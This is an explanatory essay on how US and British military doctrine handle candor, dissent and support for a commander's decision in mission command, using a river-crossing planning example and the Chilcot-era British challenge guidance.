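# Candor and disciplined disagreement in mission command: doctrine, careers and AI recommendations

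## What is mission command, and where does disagreement arise in a headquarters?

Mission command is a way of running a military force in which commanders state the purpose and the result they want and leave subordinates to decide how to achieve it. The American, British and German armed forces all use some version of it. They also expect officers to show candor by telling superiors what they believe to be true, even when it is unwelcome, and then to carry out the superior's decision. This is already hard when the disputed plan is a colleague's work, and officers now face the same problem with recommendations from AI software.

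Mission command is the U.S. Army's approach to command and control in which subordinates have the power to make decisions and execution is decentralized, as far as is "appropriate to the situation" (*Mission Command*, ADP 6-0, 2019, para. 1-14). Command and control is the broader term and covers any exercise of authority by a designated commander over the forces under their command, even when the commander prescribes every move. For some years the Army blurred the two by using "mission command" for a philosophy, a group of staff tasks and the computer systems that supported them. *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* (Stenson and Crisco, 2019) reported that the 2019 rewrite was meant to clear up the resulting ambiguity.

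The last words of the definition matter. Under paragraphs 1-24 and 1-25, commanders decide case by case how tightly to control their subordinates. An air assault or a river crossing needs many units to act in step, so a commander will control it closely. Subordinates have far more freedom in a pursuit. Even in a tightly controlled operation, the Army expects them to use their own judgment when an order stops making sense.

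### Origins and principles

The Army traces mission command to Prussia. After Napoleon beat the Prussian army at Jena in 1806 (the Army's manual mistakenly says 1809), reformers spent decades arguing about how to direct large armies over extended battlefields. They came to think that a commander in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, expected no plan to hold with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. He therefore wanted orders to state the objective and the specific missions and leave tactical details to the people on the spot. He also thought that a commander who kept intervening did other people's jobs, spoiled their work and took on more tasks than one person could manage. The German name for this way of commanding is *Auftragstaktik*, literally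 "mission tactics". The Prussians practised it in the wars of 1864, 1866 and 1870, and the German army wrote it into its regulations in 1888.

American officers had similar habits before they had the term. In April 1864 Ulysses S. Grant told William T. Sherman to break up Joseph E. Johnston's Confederate army and damage the enemy's war resources as far inland as he could get. Grant declined to set a plan of campaign but asked Sherman to send him one. In a reply dated six days later, Sherman set out his plan and showed that he understood Grant's aim.

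In paragraph 1-26 the U.S. Army lists seven principles that make the approach work:

- competence, in commanders, subordinates and units alike;
- mutual trust, the confidence of each that the others are reliable and can do their jobs;
- shared understanding of the situation, the purpose of the operation and the problems in the way;
- commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and desired end state;
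- mission orders, which emphasise the result to attain over the method;
- disciplined initiative, the duty to depart from a plan that no longer fits the situation in order to achieve the commander's intent;
- risk acceptance, since waiting for perfect information has dangers of its own.

Commander's intent matters most here because, under paragraph 1-45, it sets the limits within which subordinates may exercise initiative once an operation is under way. The commander writes it personally, delivers it face to face where possible, and keeps it to about a paragraph so that soldiers two levels down can remember it. In Grant's letter, the intent is to break up Johnston's army. Sherman could choose any route, but a march that left Johnston free to reinforce other Confederate armies would have violated the intent. Sherman understood this and promised to keep Johnston too busy to send troops away.

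### Commanders, staff officers and subordinate commanders

A commander holds legal authority over a unit and answers for everything it does. Commanders can delegate authority, but under paragraph 1-20 they cannot delegate responsibility. The American *Staff Officers Field Manual* (1940) already had this rule. Only the commander answered to the next level up for what the unit did or failed to do, and he could not pass that responsibility to his staff or subordinate commanders.

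Staff officers advise the commander and prepare plans and orders, but they do not command the units that carry them out. Each section covers a field such as intelligence, operations or logistics, and a chief of staff (in smaller units, an executive officer) coordinates their work. Under paragraph 2-19 of the U.S. Army's *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014), a staff acts on behalf of the commander and derives its authority from the commander. A major on the staff may know more about fuel than anyone else in the division and still have to persuade someone with the authority to halt a battalion that is about to run out of it.

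Subordinate commanders receive the order and decide how to carry out their part of it. Each has a unit and, from battalion upwards, a staff. A colonel who commands a brigade therefore hears objections from the brigade staff and may also have to raise objections with the division commander.

### From mission to order

When American headquarters have enough time, they plan using a seven-step routine called the military decision-making process. Chapter 9 of the 2014 staff manual, as amended in April 2016, lists the steps. Stenson (2022), in *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs*, announced that the Army had reissued that manual and moved the planning material into a separate manual, the U.S. Army's *Planning and Orders Production* (2022). The 2014 paragraph numbers therefore refer to the older text and should not be cited as current doctrine.

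1. Receipt of mission. An order arrives from the higher headquarters. The commander and staff work out how much time they have, and the commander gives initial guidance and warns subordinate units. As a rule the headquarters keeps a third of the time for its own planning and leaves two thirds to its subordinates.
2. Mission analysis. The staff establishes what the unit must do and why, lists facts and assumptions, and starts to develop the criteria by which it will later judge the candidate plans.
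3. Course of action development. The staff drafts those candidate plans.
4. Course of action analysis. The staff war-games each one, playing it through against the enemy's likely responses.
5. Course of action comparison. The staff sets the candidates against the criteria and arrives at a recommendation.
6. Course of action approval. The staff briefs the commander, who chooses.
7. Orders production. The staff writes the order and sends it to the units that will execute it.

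Objections can arise at several points, and they differ in kind and in their consequences. Suppose a brigade has orders to seize a river crossing by dawn so the rest of the division can pass. There is a bridge to the north and a ford to the south.

Objecting is easiest during mission analysis, when the objection is to an assumption. Paragraph 9-42 defines an assumption as something planners suppose to be true without positive proof because they cannot continue planning otherwise. The brigade's planners may assume, for example, that the northern bridge will bear a tank. An engineer who doubts this can ask for a reconnaissance without embarrassing anyone, because no plan depends on the answer yet. Paragraph 9-43 already requires commanders and staffs to keep trying to replace assumptions with facts. Disagreement can also go up to the higher headquarters at this stage. Planners may find contradictions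 in its order, and paragraph 9-29 requires a commander who finds the order confusing to seek clarification immediately.

During analysis and comparison, an officer can dispute the result of a war game, the criteria, or the weights given to the criteria. Suppose the staff gives the bridge 3 points for speed and 1 for ease of supply, and gives the ford the reverse. The bridge wins 7 to 5 if speed counts double, and the ford wins by the same margin if supply does. Two officers can therefore agree on every fact about the river and still recommend different crossings, because they disagree about what matters most to the division. The arithmetic can also go wrong. The Army amended its manual in April 2016 partly to correct errors in the instructions for weighting criteria.

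The decision briefing is the last, awkward chance to object before the commander chooses. By then the staff has usually agreed on a recommendation, much of the planning time has gone, and an officer who disagrees must object in front of the commander and the colleagues who drew up the plan. This makes an objection seem like an attack on everyone's work, when on the first day it would have been a question.

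Disagreement also arises during execution, when the objection most often comes from a subordinate commander who can see the river. Planning continues after the order goes out. In *The Operations Process* (2022), a chapter of the Army's main operations manual, the commander and staff keep assessing the operation and revise the plan through fragmentary orders, which change part of an existing order without replacing it. A report that the bridge is down should lead to a fragmentary order.

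Staffs short of time do not get all these chances to object. Under paragraph 9-13, commanders can shorten the process to fit the time available and, in an extreme case, rely largely on intuition. An Army lessons-learned handbook, *Military Decisionmaking Process*, records that units under time pressure often omit steps, both on operations and at the Army's training centres. Its foreword also describes a significant loss, over about a decade, of units' ability to plan in detail. If a headquarters drops the war game, the logistics officer loses the meeting where he or she would have pointed out that the trucks cannot use the northern road. If the officer is then unwilling to object at the briefing, the unit discovers the problem when the trucks are on the road.

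### Four kinds of disagreement

People use "disagreement" and "dissent" for several different acts. The river crossing shows how far apart they are.

| Kind | What the officer does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice that differs | Gives a recommendation unlike a colleague's while the question is still open | The operations officer recommends the bridge and the logistics officer recommends the ford. |
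| Dissent from a settled view | Argues against a position that the commander or the staff as a whole has already taken | The commander has said that the brigade will use the bridge. The logistics officer asks for ten minutes to explain why that is a mistake. |
| Departure from an order to serve its purpose | Does something other than what the order says, because the situation has changed and the commander's intent can still be met | A battalion finds the bridge destroyed, cannot reach brigade by radio, crosses at the ford and reports as soon as it can. |
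| Refusal of an order | Declines to do what the order requires | The battalion commander receives an order to shoot prisoners taken at the crossing and will not do it. |

Advice and dissent are both expressed in words, and the commander's decision stands after either, but they put the speaker in different social positions. The commander keeps a staff to provide differing advice. Dissent means telling a superior, or a roomful of people, that they are wrong, which takes more nerve even when the words are the same.

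Departure and refusal are acts. The U.S. Army treats departure as a duty, though outsiders easily mistake it for disobedience. The test in paragraph 1-59 is whether the orders and the plan still suit the situation, so an officer who argued for the ford, lost, and still prefers it has little room to depart from them. If the bridge is standing and the brigade's reasons for choosing it still hold, the battalion uses the bridge.

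The 2019 manual's example is the American parachute assault on Sicily on the night of 9–10 July 1943. Winds of up to 40 knots scattered some 3,400 paratroopers far from their drop zones. They were meant to form a buffer ahead of the seaborne landing. Instead, small groups attacked whatever enemy positions, roads and telephone lines they found nearby, and German reports put their numbers at up to ten times the true figure. The case is inspiring but easy, because the plan had plainly collapsed and the men had no time to look for someone who could give them a new one. It is harder to decide what to do when subordinates can reach their superior and the superior still thinks the plan is sound.

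An officer who refuses to shoot prisoners is rejecting the order itself, unlike the officer who crosses at the ford, who is still trying to achieve what the commander wanted. The manual's preface requires commanders, staffs and subordinates to ensure that their decisions and actions comply with the applicable law, and requires commanders to ensure that their soldiers follow the law of war.

### Why the approach depends on candor

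In paragraph 1-15, the Army justifies delegating decisions by arguing that no single person is ever well enough informed to make every important decision in combat, and that subordinate leaders often understand a battle better than their superiors do. Under the rule on responsibility, however, the commander still answers for actions that other people chose, based on facts that only they could see. A commander who dictated every movement could check whether the unit had obeyed, but one who has given only an intent needs subordinates to report when the plan is failing or when the intent makes no sense on the ground.

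Subordinates also need the commander's wider view. A battalion commander at the ford can see the water level but not the neighbouring brigade, whose artillery may be about to fire on the southern bank. Under paragraph 1-64, subordinates therefore report a changed situation and their proposed response before acting, if time permits, so that the commander can judge the effect on the rest of the force. This is also why the Army wants commanders to hear views that contradict those of higher-ranking officers, however individual commanders may feel about it.

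Hill and Niemi (2017), in *The Trouble with Mission Command*, disputed the premise that the person closest to the fighting knows best. They argued that the Army had turned one useful method into a creed, and pointed out that the Macedonian phalanx and the Roman maniple worked because nobody in them made independent decisions. They also argued that modern sensors are making knowledge of current events widely available, so a distant headquarters may detect things, such as electronic signals, that a soldier at the front cannot. In their view, the ability to grasp what the facts mean remains scarce, and whoever has it should make the decision, whether that is a battalion commander at the front or a staff officer far from the battle.

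They argue well against delegating by habit, but their argument does not reduce the need for candor, and for staff officers it probably increases it. A battalion commander who understands the situation better than the brigade does can sometimes act on that understanding, but a staff officer in the same position has no troops to move and can only speak up unless the commander hands over the decision.

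## What does American doctrine ask of a subordinate who disagrees?

An American staff officer who disagrees with the commander must say so before the commander decides and support the decision afterwards. The U.S. Army's 2014 staff manual includes both duties in paragraph 2-19. Under that paragraph, commanders insist on frank dialogue with their staff officers, who give honest, independent recommendations and then "support and implement" the commander's decision even if they recommended something else. The Marine Corps has the same norm in its basic doctrine, *Warfighting* (MCDP 1, 1997). Marines owe a commander their honest professional opinion until the commander has reached and stated a decision, and must then support it as if it were their own.

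Under the two-phase rule, officers should speak freely before a decision and support it afterwards. The rule can be hard to apply because the Army gives more guidance on the spirit in which officers should speak than on when they have to stop.

### Candor before the decision

The U.S. Army treats candor as part of shared understanding in its 2019 manual on mission command (paragraphs 1-39 to 1-41). Commanders and staffs question each other's information and ideas throughout an operation and discuss their disagreements frankly. People should be able to offer opinions and recommendations "without fear of reproach", even if these contradict the ideas of higher-ranking officers. Commanders recognise that they do not know everything and may learn something from even the most junior subordinate.

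Most of these instructions are for commanders. Paragraph 1-40 states that effective collaboration is impossible unless the commander enables it. Paragraph 1-43 adds that commanders can help by making sure their demeanor and mannerisms do not contradict what they say. For example, a brigade commander who asks for objections while packing up the maps discourages the staff from offering any.

Paragraph 1-39 also calls for building consensus, which can conflict with frank disagreement. In the river-crossing example, the staff can reach consensus on the bridge by answering the logistics officer's objection or by wearing the officer down, and the commander may not be able to tell which happened. Paragraph 1-44 eases the problem a little, because it places understanding the intended outcome above agreeing on how to achieve it. The logistics officer has to accept that the brigade must hold a crossing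 by dawn, but does not have to agree with using the bridge.

The U.S. Army's 2014 staff manual gives more guidance to the person who must object. Paragraph 2-15 treats giving unwelcome advice as a matter of discipline and self-confidence. According to the manual, all staff work serves the commander, even when the commander rejects the recommendation, so staff officers should not give a "half effort" just because they expect to be overruled. It adds that alternative and possibly unpopular views help the commander make good decisions.

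The warning about half efforts is useful because a commander can be denied a real choice even when nobody suppresses dissent. An officer who expects the commander to choose the bridge may do thin work on the ford, with no fuel figures and a guess at the water level. The ford then loses the comparison because the work was thin, and the officer may not even have noticed holding back.

Under paragraph 2-12, staff officers must also judge whether there is adequate justification for accepting a conclusion as true, even if they have no objection of their own. For example, if the operations officer reports that a bridge will hold a tank, the engineer should ask what evidence supports that. Sergeants on the staff share this duty because, under paragraph 2-34, noncommissioned officers should also give expert advice.

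### Which texts are current?

The duty to recommend is older than the present manuals. The U.S. Army's *FM 101-5* (1997) listed making recommendations among the responsibilities common to all staff officers, and paragraph 2-8 of the 2014 manual still included it.

The 2014 wording may have changed when the Army reissued the staff manual in 2022. Stenson reported that the manual now dealt solely with the command and control system, with chapters on people, processes, the network and command posts. Stenson also mentioned updated terminology, but no change to the rule on staff advice. This is weak evidence that the rule stayed the same, because a press announcement is unlikely to list every altered paragraph.

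The U.S. Army's 2019 mission command manual refers readers to separate Army manuals on leadership. *Army Leadership and the Profession* (2019) replaced earlier manuals on leadership and on the Army profession. The Army amended the companion field manual, *Developing Leaders* (2022), on 20 February 2025, so citations to the original text may be out of date.

Guidance for joint forces, which combine several services, instead emphasizes a thorough understanding of the commander's intent at every level and a command climate of mutual trust and understanding. A Joint Chiefs of Staff focus paper on mission command quotes a passage of joint doctrine that lists both as requirements and directs subordinate leaders to act aggressively and independently. The passage contains no rule on when to argue with the commander, although an officer would find it hard to argue in a headquarters without that trust.

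### The case for the two-phase rule

The main argument for the rule is that an objection becomes less useful and more disruptive with time. Before the commander decides, raising it takes a few minutes of a meeting and can still change the decision. Once the order goes out, changing the decision means turning units around, and an officer who acts on the objection without permission can do harm even when the objection is right.

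Suppose the bridge and the ford would both work, but the ford is slightly better. If the whole brigade uses the bridge, it loses a little time. If the logistics officer still thinks the ford is better and quietly sends the fuel trucks there, the tanks reach the far bank without fuel. Paragraph 1-63 of the 2019 manual addresses this kind of risk by instructing subordinates to weigh the benefit of acting on their own against the risk of disrupting the coordination of the whole operation.

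The commander's responsibility for the result is another reason for staff officers to give full effort to a plan they argued against. If they could withhold effort after losing the argument, the commander would answer for the failure of a plan that nobody had properly tried.

The Field Grade Leader's *Support Your Commander*, a practitioner's essay on a military leadership blog, warns that constant argument and resistance, active or passive, can bring an organisation to a halt. It says that after the decision, officers should stop asking who has the better idea and start asking how best to accomplish the task. It also points out that a civilian can quit over a bad decision but a soldier cannot. The military therefore needs a rule for people who disagree and have to stay, and it has good reason to hear them out before the decision, since they will have to carry it out even if they still disagree.

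Less obviously, a commander can tolerate candor more easily when subordinates reliably support the final decision. A commander who is sure that the staff will carry out any decision can treat an objection as information. If objectors tended to stall, every objection would be an early sign of trouble, and the commander would have a reason to discourage objections.

All these arguments depend on the assumption that acting together on a somewhat worse plan is better than acting separately on a better one. This is usually true when officers weigh the same facts differently, for example when they disagree about whether speed matters more than supply. It is not true when they disagree about a fact that makes the plan impossible, such as a bridge being too weak for tanks. The rule is therefore weakest when someone in the room knows a fact that the commander does not.

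"Support" must also mean more than "implement", or the Army would not need both words. Informal career advice on a U.S. Department of Defense website offers a demanding reading. Once the boss decides, subordinates execute "with every fiber of your being", and sabotaging the decision is underhanded and bad for the organisation. But officers can support a decision without believing it was right. The logistics officer who lost the argument can support the decision by writing the best possible fuel plan for the bridge and using their doubts to propose a contingency plan for the ford.

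### When has the commander decided?

The clearest point of decision in the seven-step planning process is the briefing at which the commander approves a course of action, but commanders make smaller choices long before then. They give initial guidance, set priorities and sometimes rule options out. Suppose the brigade commander says on the first day, "Plan for the bridge." Read strictly, this is a decision the staff must support, so the time for candor ends before anyone has looked at the ford. Read more loosely, it is guidance, and the logistics officer may argue for the ford until the approval briefing.

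The Army's rule on staff advice does not settle what counts as "before the decision", and its definition of decision making does not help much. Paragraph 1-83 of the U.S. Army's 2019 manual defines decision making as selecting the course of action most favourable to accomplishing the mission. The definition also covers adjusting plans during execution and knowing whether and when to decide. By that definition, a commander keeps deciding until the operation ends, so "before the decision" is not a single period.

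The looser reading fits the purpose of the rule better. The argument for silence is that reopening a question causes disruption, but on the first day it causes little because no unit has moved. Still, a staff has limited time, and it will never finish a plan if it keeps reopening the commander's early guidance.

The Marine Corps's wording helps subordinates tell when a question is closed. If a decision has to be stated as well as reached, the question stays open even after the commander has privately settled on the bridge, and subordinates need not treat a disapproving look as an order. The wording doesn't settle whether a remark such as "I'm leaning towards the bridge" is a decision, but an officer who hears it can ask, which takes a few seconds and is much safer than guessing.

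### Does new information reopen the question?

On any reasonable reading of the texts, doctrine still requires subordinates to speak up after a decision if the facts change. Staffs keep revising the plan during execution, and paragraph 1-42 of the 2019 manual describes shared understanding as perishable. A staff officer who learns at midnight that a bridge in the plan is down, and keeps quiet out of loyalty to the decision, has misunderstood what doctrine requires. Whether a subordinate commander may respond to the loss of the bridge without permission is a separate question about departing from orders.

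Even the strict advice from the U.S. Department of Defense, which allows subordinates one chance to disagree with the boss, keeps this duty. It tells them to pass on anything that might surprise the boss and to have the courage to present bad news, which "never gets better with time". Reporting that the bridge is down states a fact, so it does not use up the officer's one chance to disagree.

The difficult cases fall between new information and a repeated complaint. Suppose the logistics officer finds, an hour after the briefing, that someone on the staff counted the same fuel trucks twice. Conditions at the river haven't changed, but the commander chose the bridge based on a wrong figure. The purpose of the rule suggests asking whether the commander had this information when deciding. If not, the officer should bring it up, even if it was already in a spreadsheet. If the commander heard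 the point and gave it little weight, repeating it more forcefully adds nothing.

The test is still hard to apply in some cases. An engineer might warn the commander that a bridge looks doubtful, then later receive a photograph of a crack in one of its piers. The commander already knows about the doubt but not about the crack. A cautious engineer sends the photograph with one sentence on what it means, without adding "as I said this morning".

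### Who may hear the objection, and how often?

The 2014 rule on frank dialogue does not limit where or how many times officers may disagree, so officers have developed their own conventions, which differ from one another.

Lt. Col. David Gladish, who commanded an Army Reserve detachment in Germany that teaches mid-career officers, described a set of limits in an article published by the Association of the United States Army (AUSA). He took them from Gen. James Rainey, then the head of Army Futures Command, who used "public" to mean small groups.

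| Setting | Before the decision | After the decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In private with the commander | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| In a small group | Acceptable | Not acceptable |

Wherever Rainey permitted disagreement, he required it to be respectful and to include recommendations or alternative solutions. In this version, subordinates may still disagree after the commander decides, but only with the commander. The logistics officer may still object in private after the briefing, but may not tell the battalion commanders that the plan is a mistake.

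The Department of Defense's advice is stricter on both points. Subordinates may make their counterargument only once, and not in public unless the boss asks for it. An officer who followed Rainey's limits under a commander with this stricter view would break both rules by objecting in the planning meeting and raising the objection again afterwards. Neither set of limits is doctrine, so an officer joining a new headquarters has to find out which convention the commander follows, ideally by asking before a disagreement arises.

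Rainey's version fits the reasons for the rule better. A private conversation after the decision does little to divide the brigade, and it gives the commander a chance to catch an error. Public argument after the decision can leave subordinates wondering which plan to believe in. Before the decision, however, a ban on speaking in front of others would waste the staff's knowledge. If the logistics officer raises the fuel problem in private, the engineer who knows about the bridge never hears it and cannot add that information.

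*Support Your Commander* also asks for a solution to go with any criticism. This demand is more doubtful. It does discourage people who only want to find fault with a plan, but paragraphs 2-15 and 2-19 of the 2014 manual don't include it, and applying it strictly would silence some of the most valuable objections. An engineer may know that a bridge will not hold but have no idea how else to cross the river, and the commander still needs to hear about the bridge.

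### Who has to prove what?

Before a decision, the Army requires little of a subordinate who disagrees. Under paragraph 1-40 of the 2019 manual, people may offer views based on their expertise, experience and insight, without having to show that the commander is wrong. They will usually need more than that to change the commander's mind. In the AUSA article, Gladish described being willing to change position if the staff showed the facts and the value of another course of action. The staff therefore has to persuade the commander, which is natural when one person has the authority to decide.

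The commander has no matching duty to give reasons. Under paragraph 2-14 of the 2014 manual, commanders may change their minds or redirect the staff without explaining why, and staff officers adjust. Commanders can have good reasons for not explaining, such as lack of time or orders they cannot yet discuss. But without an explanation, the officer who objected cannot tell whether the commander weighed the fuel problem and accepted the risk or did not grasp it, and the test for reopening a question depends on which of these happened.

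Subordinate commanders are in a stronger position than staff officers. Paragraph 1-72 of the U.S. Army's 2019 manual tells subordinates to report what they intend to do, as far as possible, and then do it unless the commander specifically denies permission. A battalion commander who reports a plan to post a company at the ford can therefore treat silence as consent, while a staff officer who recommends the same move needs the commander's approval.

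### What protects the person who objects?

The Army's paragraphs on candor contain no procedure for objecting. They do not prescribe wording, give the objector a right to have the commander note the disagreement, or name anyone else who must hear it. Written staff work is a partial exception. Army staffs circulate formal papers for coordination before the commander sees them, and a section that disagrees can enter a nonconcurrence. Paragraph 2-19 gives no comparable right to an officer who objects at a hurried decision briefing, though a note-taker may write the objection down.

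A staff officer who disagrees can have trouble reaching the commander. Paragraph 2-32 of the U.S. Army's 2014 manual makes the chief of staff responsible for coordinating and directing the staff's work. The Army does not explain there, or in the rule on frank dialogue, whether a logistics officer overruled by the chief of staff may still take the objection to the commander. Regulations give the inspector general, the senior military lawyer and the chaplain direct access by putting them on the commander's personal staff (para. 2-24), but the logistics officer may have to rely on the chief of staff's sense of fairness.

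The promise of candor without reproach also depends on the commander, who is the person most likely to resent the objection. Citing *Speak Up*, a book by Megan Reitz and John Higgins, Gladish described speaking truth to power as telling something unwelcome to a person who can punish the speaker. He told officers to speak anyway, even when the people who evaluate their performance disagree. He thought an open-door policy was not enough, so he held an hour-long initial counselling session with every member of the unit and talked regularly to instructors and support staff as well as to his leadership team. These habits are sensible, but they help only subordinates whose commanders adopt them. American law separately forbids reprisals for certain protected communications.

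The Army gives more protection to subordinates who act on their own initiative than to those who offer candid advice. Paragraph 1-65 of the 2019 manual requires commanders to accept risk and to stand behind subordinates' good-faith mistakes in training. The manual also reprints a 1941 rule that inaction and neglected opportunities deserve harsher censure than an error of judgment. The paragraphs on candor do not require a commander to stand behind an officer whose objection turns out to be wrong, and they do not treat silence at the briefing as worse than a mistaken warning. An officer who is only fairly sure that the bridge is unsafe can therefore expect some embarrassment for objecting if it holds, and may escape blame for keeping quiet if it falls.

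## What does British doctrine ask of a subordinate who disagrees?

British guidance on disagreeing with a superior took its present form after the Iraq war. The British Army expects roughly what the U.S. Army expects, which is candor before a decision and commitment after it, but gives much more instruction to the superior who hears the objection.

### The Iraq Inquiry

The Iraq Inquiry (2016), chaired by the former senior civil servant Sir John Chilcot, examined British policy on Iraq from 2001 to 2009. Chilcot said when he presented its report on 6 July 2016 that the policy had rested on flawed intelligence and assessments. "They were not challenged and they should have been," he said (Fortune, 2016).

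Part of the trouble was that people had no way to object. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, noted that the Cabinet had lacked the opportunity to challenge policy as it developed. Experts on the Defence Intelligence Staff also had no opportunity to challenge the intelligence, and nobody told the committee responsible for assessing it. Civil Service World's *Chilcot Iraq report* quoted the Inquiry as saying that a cabinet committee or a more structured process would have let ministers "probe and challenge" proposals before deciding. Geoff Hoon, the former defence secretary, told the Inquiry that other cabinet ministers had never joined discussions about deploying specific forces during his time at the ministry.

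*Iraq inquiry chair Sir John Chilcot calls on senior civil servants* (Foster, 2016) reports that Chilcot, giving evidence to MPs, also urged officials to "take their courage in both hands". But he linked courage to the setting, saying that formal government creates a duty to challenge that is absent from an informal chat on a sofa.

The Institute for Government thought Chilcot had paid too little attention to the pressure of the American timetable. This is a fair point, and time pressure also leads some staffs to drop their war games.

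### The Good Operation

The Ministry of Defence set up a team under a director, Roger Hutton, to go through the report line by line. According to Cobseo, a confederation of service charities, one of the team's aims was to create a culture open to challenge. The main product was *The Good Operation* (2018), a handbook with a ten-part checklist for planners that runs from "why do we care?" to whether the policy is working.

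In the handbook, the ministry interprets the Inquiry as a finding about groupthink, in which people think so alike that the group makes irrational or dysfunctional decisions. As part of the remedy, it advises planners to use red teams (independent groups that challenge the plan), war games, and "pre-mortems", in which people imagine that the plan has failed and work out why. It also advises them to worry if something is obviously wrong and nobody is questioning it, or if politics or military planning, rather than events, is shortening the timetable. On page 13, the ministry says that inviting and offering challenge is a duty and "not optional".

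The handbook also calls for a retrievable record of key decisions and the reasons for them (page 15), but not a record of who disagreed. A headquarters could therefore fully record why it chose the bridge in the river-crossing example without recording the logistics officer's warning about fuel.

In a written answer to Parliament, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the ministry said it had introduced its *Guide to Reasonable Challenge* across the department and added training on challenge, including at the Defence Academy. It had no plans to publish further progress reports, so outsiders have little evidence of whether the guide or the training changed behaviour.

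### Challenge as a duty of followers

The ministry wrote the handbook for policy staff and stated that it was not military doctrine, but the British Army reprinted the guide in *A British Army Followership Doctrine Note* (2023), published by its Centre for Army Leadership at Sandhurst. Followership means willingly accepting the influence of others to achieve a shared outcome. It is a role, not a rank, so a brigade commander who leads several thousand soldiers also follows the division commander.

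Paragraph 32 gives followers a "duty and responsibility to challenge" and leaders a duty to make challenge possible. Paragraph 21e requires leaders to treat such challenge as loyal. The Army illustrates misplaced loyalty with the killing of Baha Mousa, an Iraqi who died in British custody in 2003. Soldiers protected one another with what a later Army report called a "wall of silence", which it judged to be a lack of integrity, not loyalty.

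Paragraphs 43 to 50 explain why the Army thinks it has to spell this out. People tend to obey authority and conform to their group, and an army's hierarchy and regimental identities strengthen both tendencies. The chain of command is necessary because someone must answer for decisions that put lives at risk. But if leaders rely too heavily on rank, people stop talking openly, and the Army loses the initiative that mission command depends on.

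The Army places challenge on a spectrum with three parts:

- **Valued feedback** is information or a view about an action, event or performance. It should aim at improvement, suggest something the recipient can act on, and show some empathy (para. 46a).
- **Constructive challenge** means questioning an established view, pointing out a mistake or presenting an alternative, for the good of the team or the task. It needs "high intellectual friction and low social friction" (para. 46b). Two officers might attack each other's figures on the ford all morning and still have lunch together.
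- **Intelligent disobedience** means contravening an order because of new or conflicting information, or a moral dilemma, that the leader does not know about and perhaps cannot be told about. In extreme cases it also covers orders that the follower judges immoral, unethical or unlawful (para. 47).

The spectrum is easy to remember, but it puts feedback and disobedience on the same scale, so an officer might wrongly conclude that disobedience is the next step when feedback fails. Under paragraph 47, wilful disobedience remains a serious offence. The logistics officer whose argument for the ford has failed has no new information and faces no moral dilemma, and so has no licence to disobey.

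In paragraph 48, the Army warns that followers must judge what level of challenge is appropriate, because others may see ill-judged challenge as deliberately disruptive, and disrespectful or unconstructive challenge as insubordinate. The Army gives no test for telling acceptable challenge from these kinds. It also does not say whose view counts, though in practice it will usually be that of the superior whose plan is being challenged.

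The next paragraph, by contrast, calls for psychological safety, a shared belief that people can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting ignorance or disagreeing with the boss. At its highest stage, people can challenge the status quo without reprisal or damage to their reputation. An officer who reads both paragraphs learns that good units protect objectors, but still has to guess whether their own unit does. The Army's inspectorate had conceded in 2022 that a hierarchical organisation can see a challenge culture as anathema.

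### Five types of follower

In paragraph 39, the Army uses a model by the American academic Robert Kelley, who classified followers by how actively they engage and how independently they think. The last column of the table below applies the model to a logistics officer on the brigade staff.

| Type | Thinking | Engagement | At the river crossing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exemplary ("stars") | Independent and critical | Active | Argues for the ford, loses, and writes the best fuel plan for the bridge |
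| Alienated ("cynics") | Independent and critical | Passive or destructive | Says little at the briefing and complains to colleagues afterwards |
| Passive ("sheep") | Uncritical | Passive | Never compares the crossings, because nobody asked for a comparison |
| Conformist ("yes people") | Uncritical | Active | Works late to prove that the commander's favourite is best |
| Pragmatist ("survivors") | Depends on personal risk and reward | Depends on personal risk and reward | Finds out what the commander prefers before forming a view |

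The star and the cynic have both spotted the fuel problem, and a commander who dislikes criticism may find them equally annoying. Unlike the cynic, the star tells the person who can fix it and works for the plan afterwards, as the two-phase rule requires. The Army quotes William McRaven, a retired American admiral, who similarly advises subordinates to raise their concerns with the commanding officer but not to go back to the team room and roll their eyes.

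The Army supports the model by citing its 30-year dominance in academic thinking, which shows that it is popular, not that it predicts how soldiers behave. The labels also make silence look like a character flaw, although the Army lists leaders, peers, climate and task among the influences on behaviour in the same paragraph. A commander who punishes one "star" may soon turn the rest of the staff into "survivors", especially if that commander writes their annual reports.

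### The guide to constructive challenge

Appendix 1 of the Followership Doctrine Note is the ministry's guide with few changes, except that the Army calls challenge "constructive" where the ministry called it "reasonable". It has separate advice for the two sides. Those who receive a challenge should:

- not take it personally, because it concerns the issue;
- make it known that they welcome challenge, create space for it, and recognise that it might lead to change;
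- seek real diversity of thought, beyond shades of the mainstream view;
- let people explain a different view fully, give them credit for it, and not expect them to have a solution on the spot;
- show that they are giving the challenge serious thought, and check that people are not just telling them what they want to hear;
- respond respectfully, never belittle a view, and never sideline the person who offered it, even after the event;
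- explain their reasoning if they reject the challenge, with evidence when necessary;
- encourage the use of evidence from outside the organisation;
- support peers and junior colleagues who want to raise a challenge with someone more senior.

Those who offer a challenge should:

- be courteous;
- explain the logic of their view, provide evidence, and keep it short and relevant;
- keep it professional and respect the approach they are disputing;
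- choose the moment and the medium, since a private talk or small meeting may work better than a big meeting where people are taking positions;
- speak up before it is too difficult to change course;
- accept the decision if it stays the same.

The guide requires a little more of an objector than the U.S. Army does, because an American staff officer may offer a view based on experience, without evidence. An engineer with a bad feeling about a bridge should probably mention it under either army's rules, but a British engineer has more reason to hesitate. But some American officers demand that objectors offer a solution, which the guide does not require.

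The guide's advice on timing is sound, but its advice on setting has a drawback, because colleagues cannot add what they know to an objection made in private. The guide only suggests that a smaller meeting "may be more appropriate", so it doesn't forbid speaking in front of the whole staff. The ministry wrote it for people developing policy, and its preference for a "gently probing conversation or email" is of limited use to a battalion commander who has just found the bridge destroyed.

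The British guide departs most clearly from American practice in asking commanders to explain why they reject an objection. Under the U.S. Army's 2014 staff manual, commanders may redirect their staff without giving a reason. A British commander who follows the guide would, for example, tell the logistics officer that the division can send more fuel trucks by noon. The officer then knows that the commander understood the problem, and that learning the trucks are not coming would justify raising it again.

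The rule against sidelining is equally valuable but much harder to check. A commander can sideline someone by leaving them off an email list or giving the interesting job to another officer, and can usually offer an innocent explanation. The words "even after the event" do show that the ministry expected some superiors to wait before sidelining a subordinate who had disagreed.

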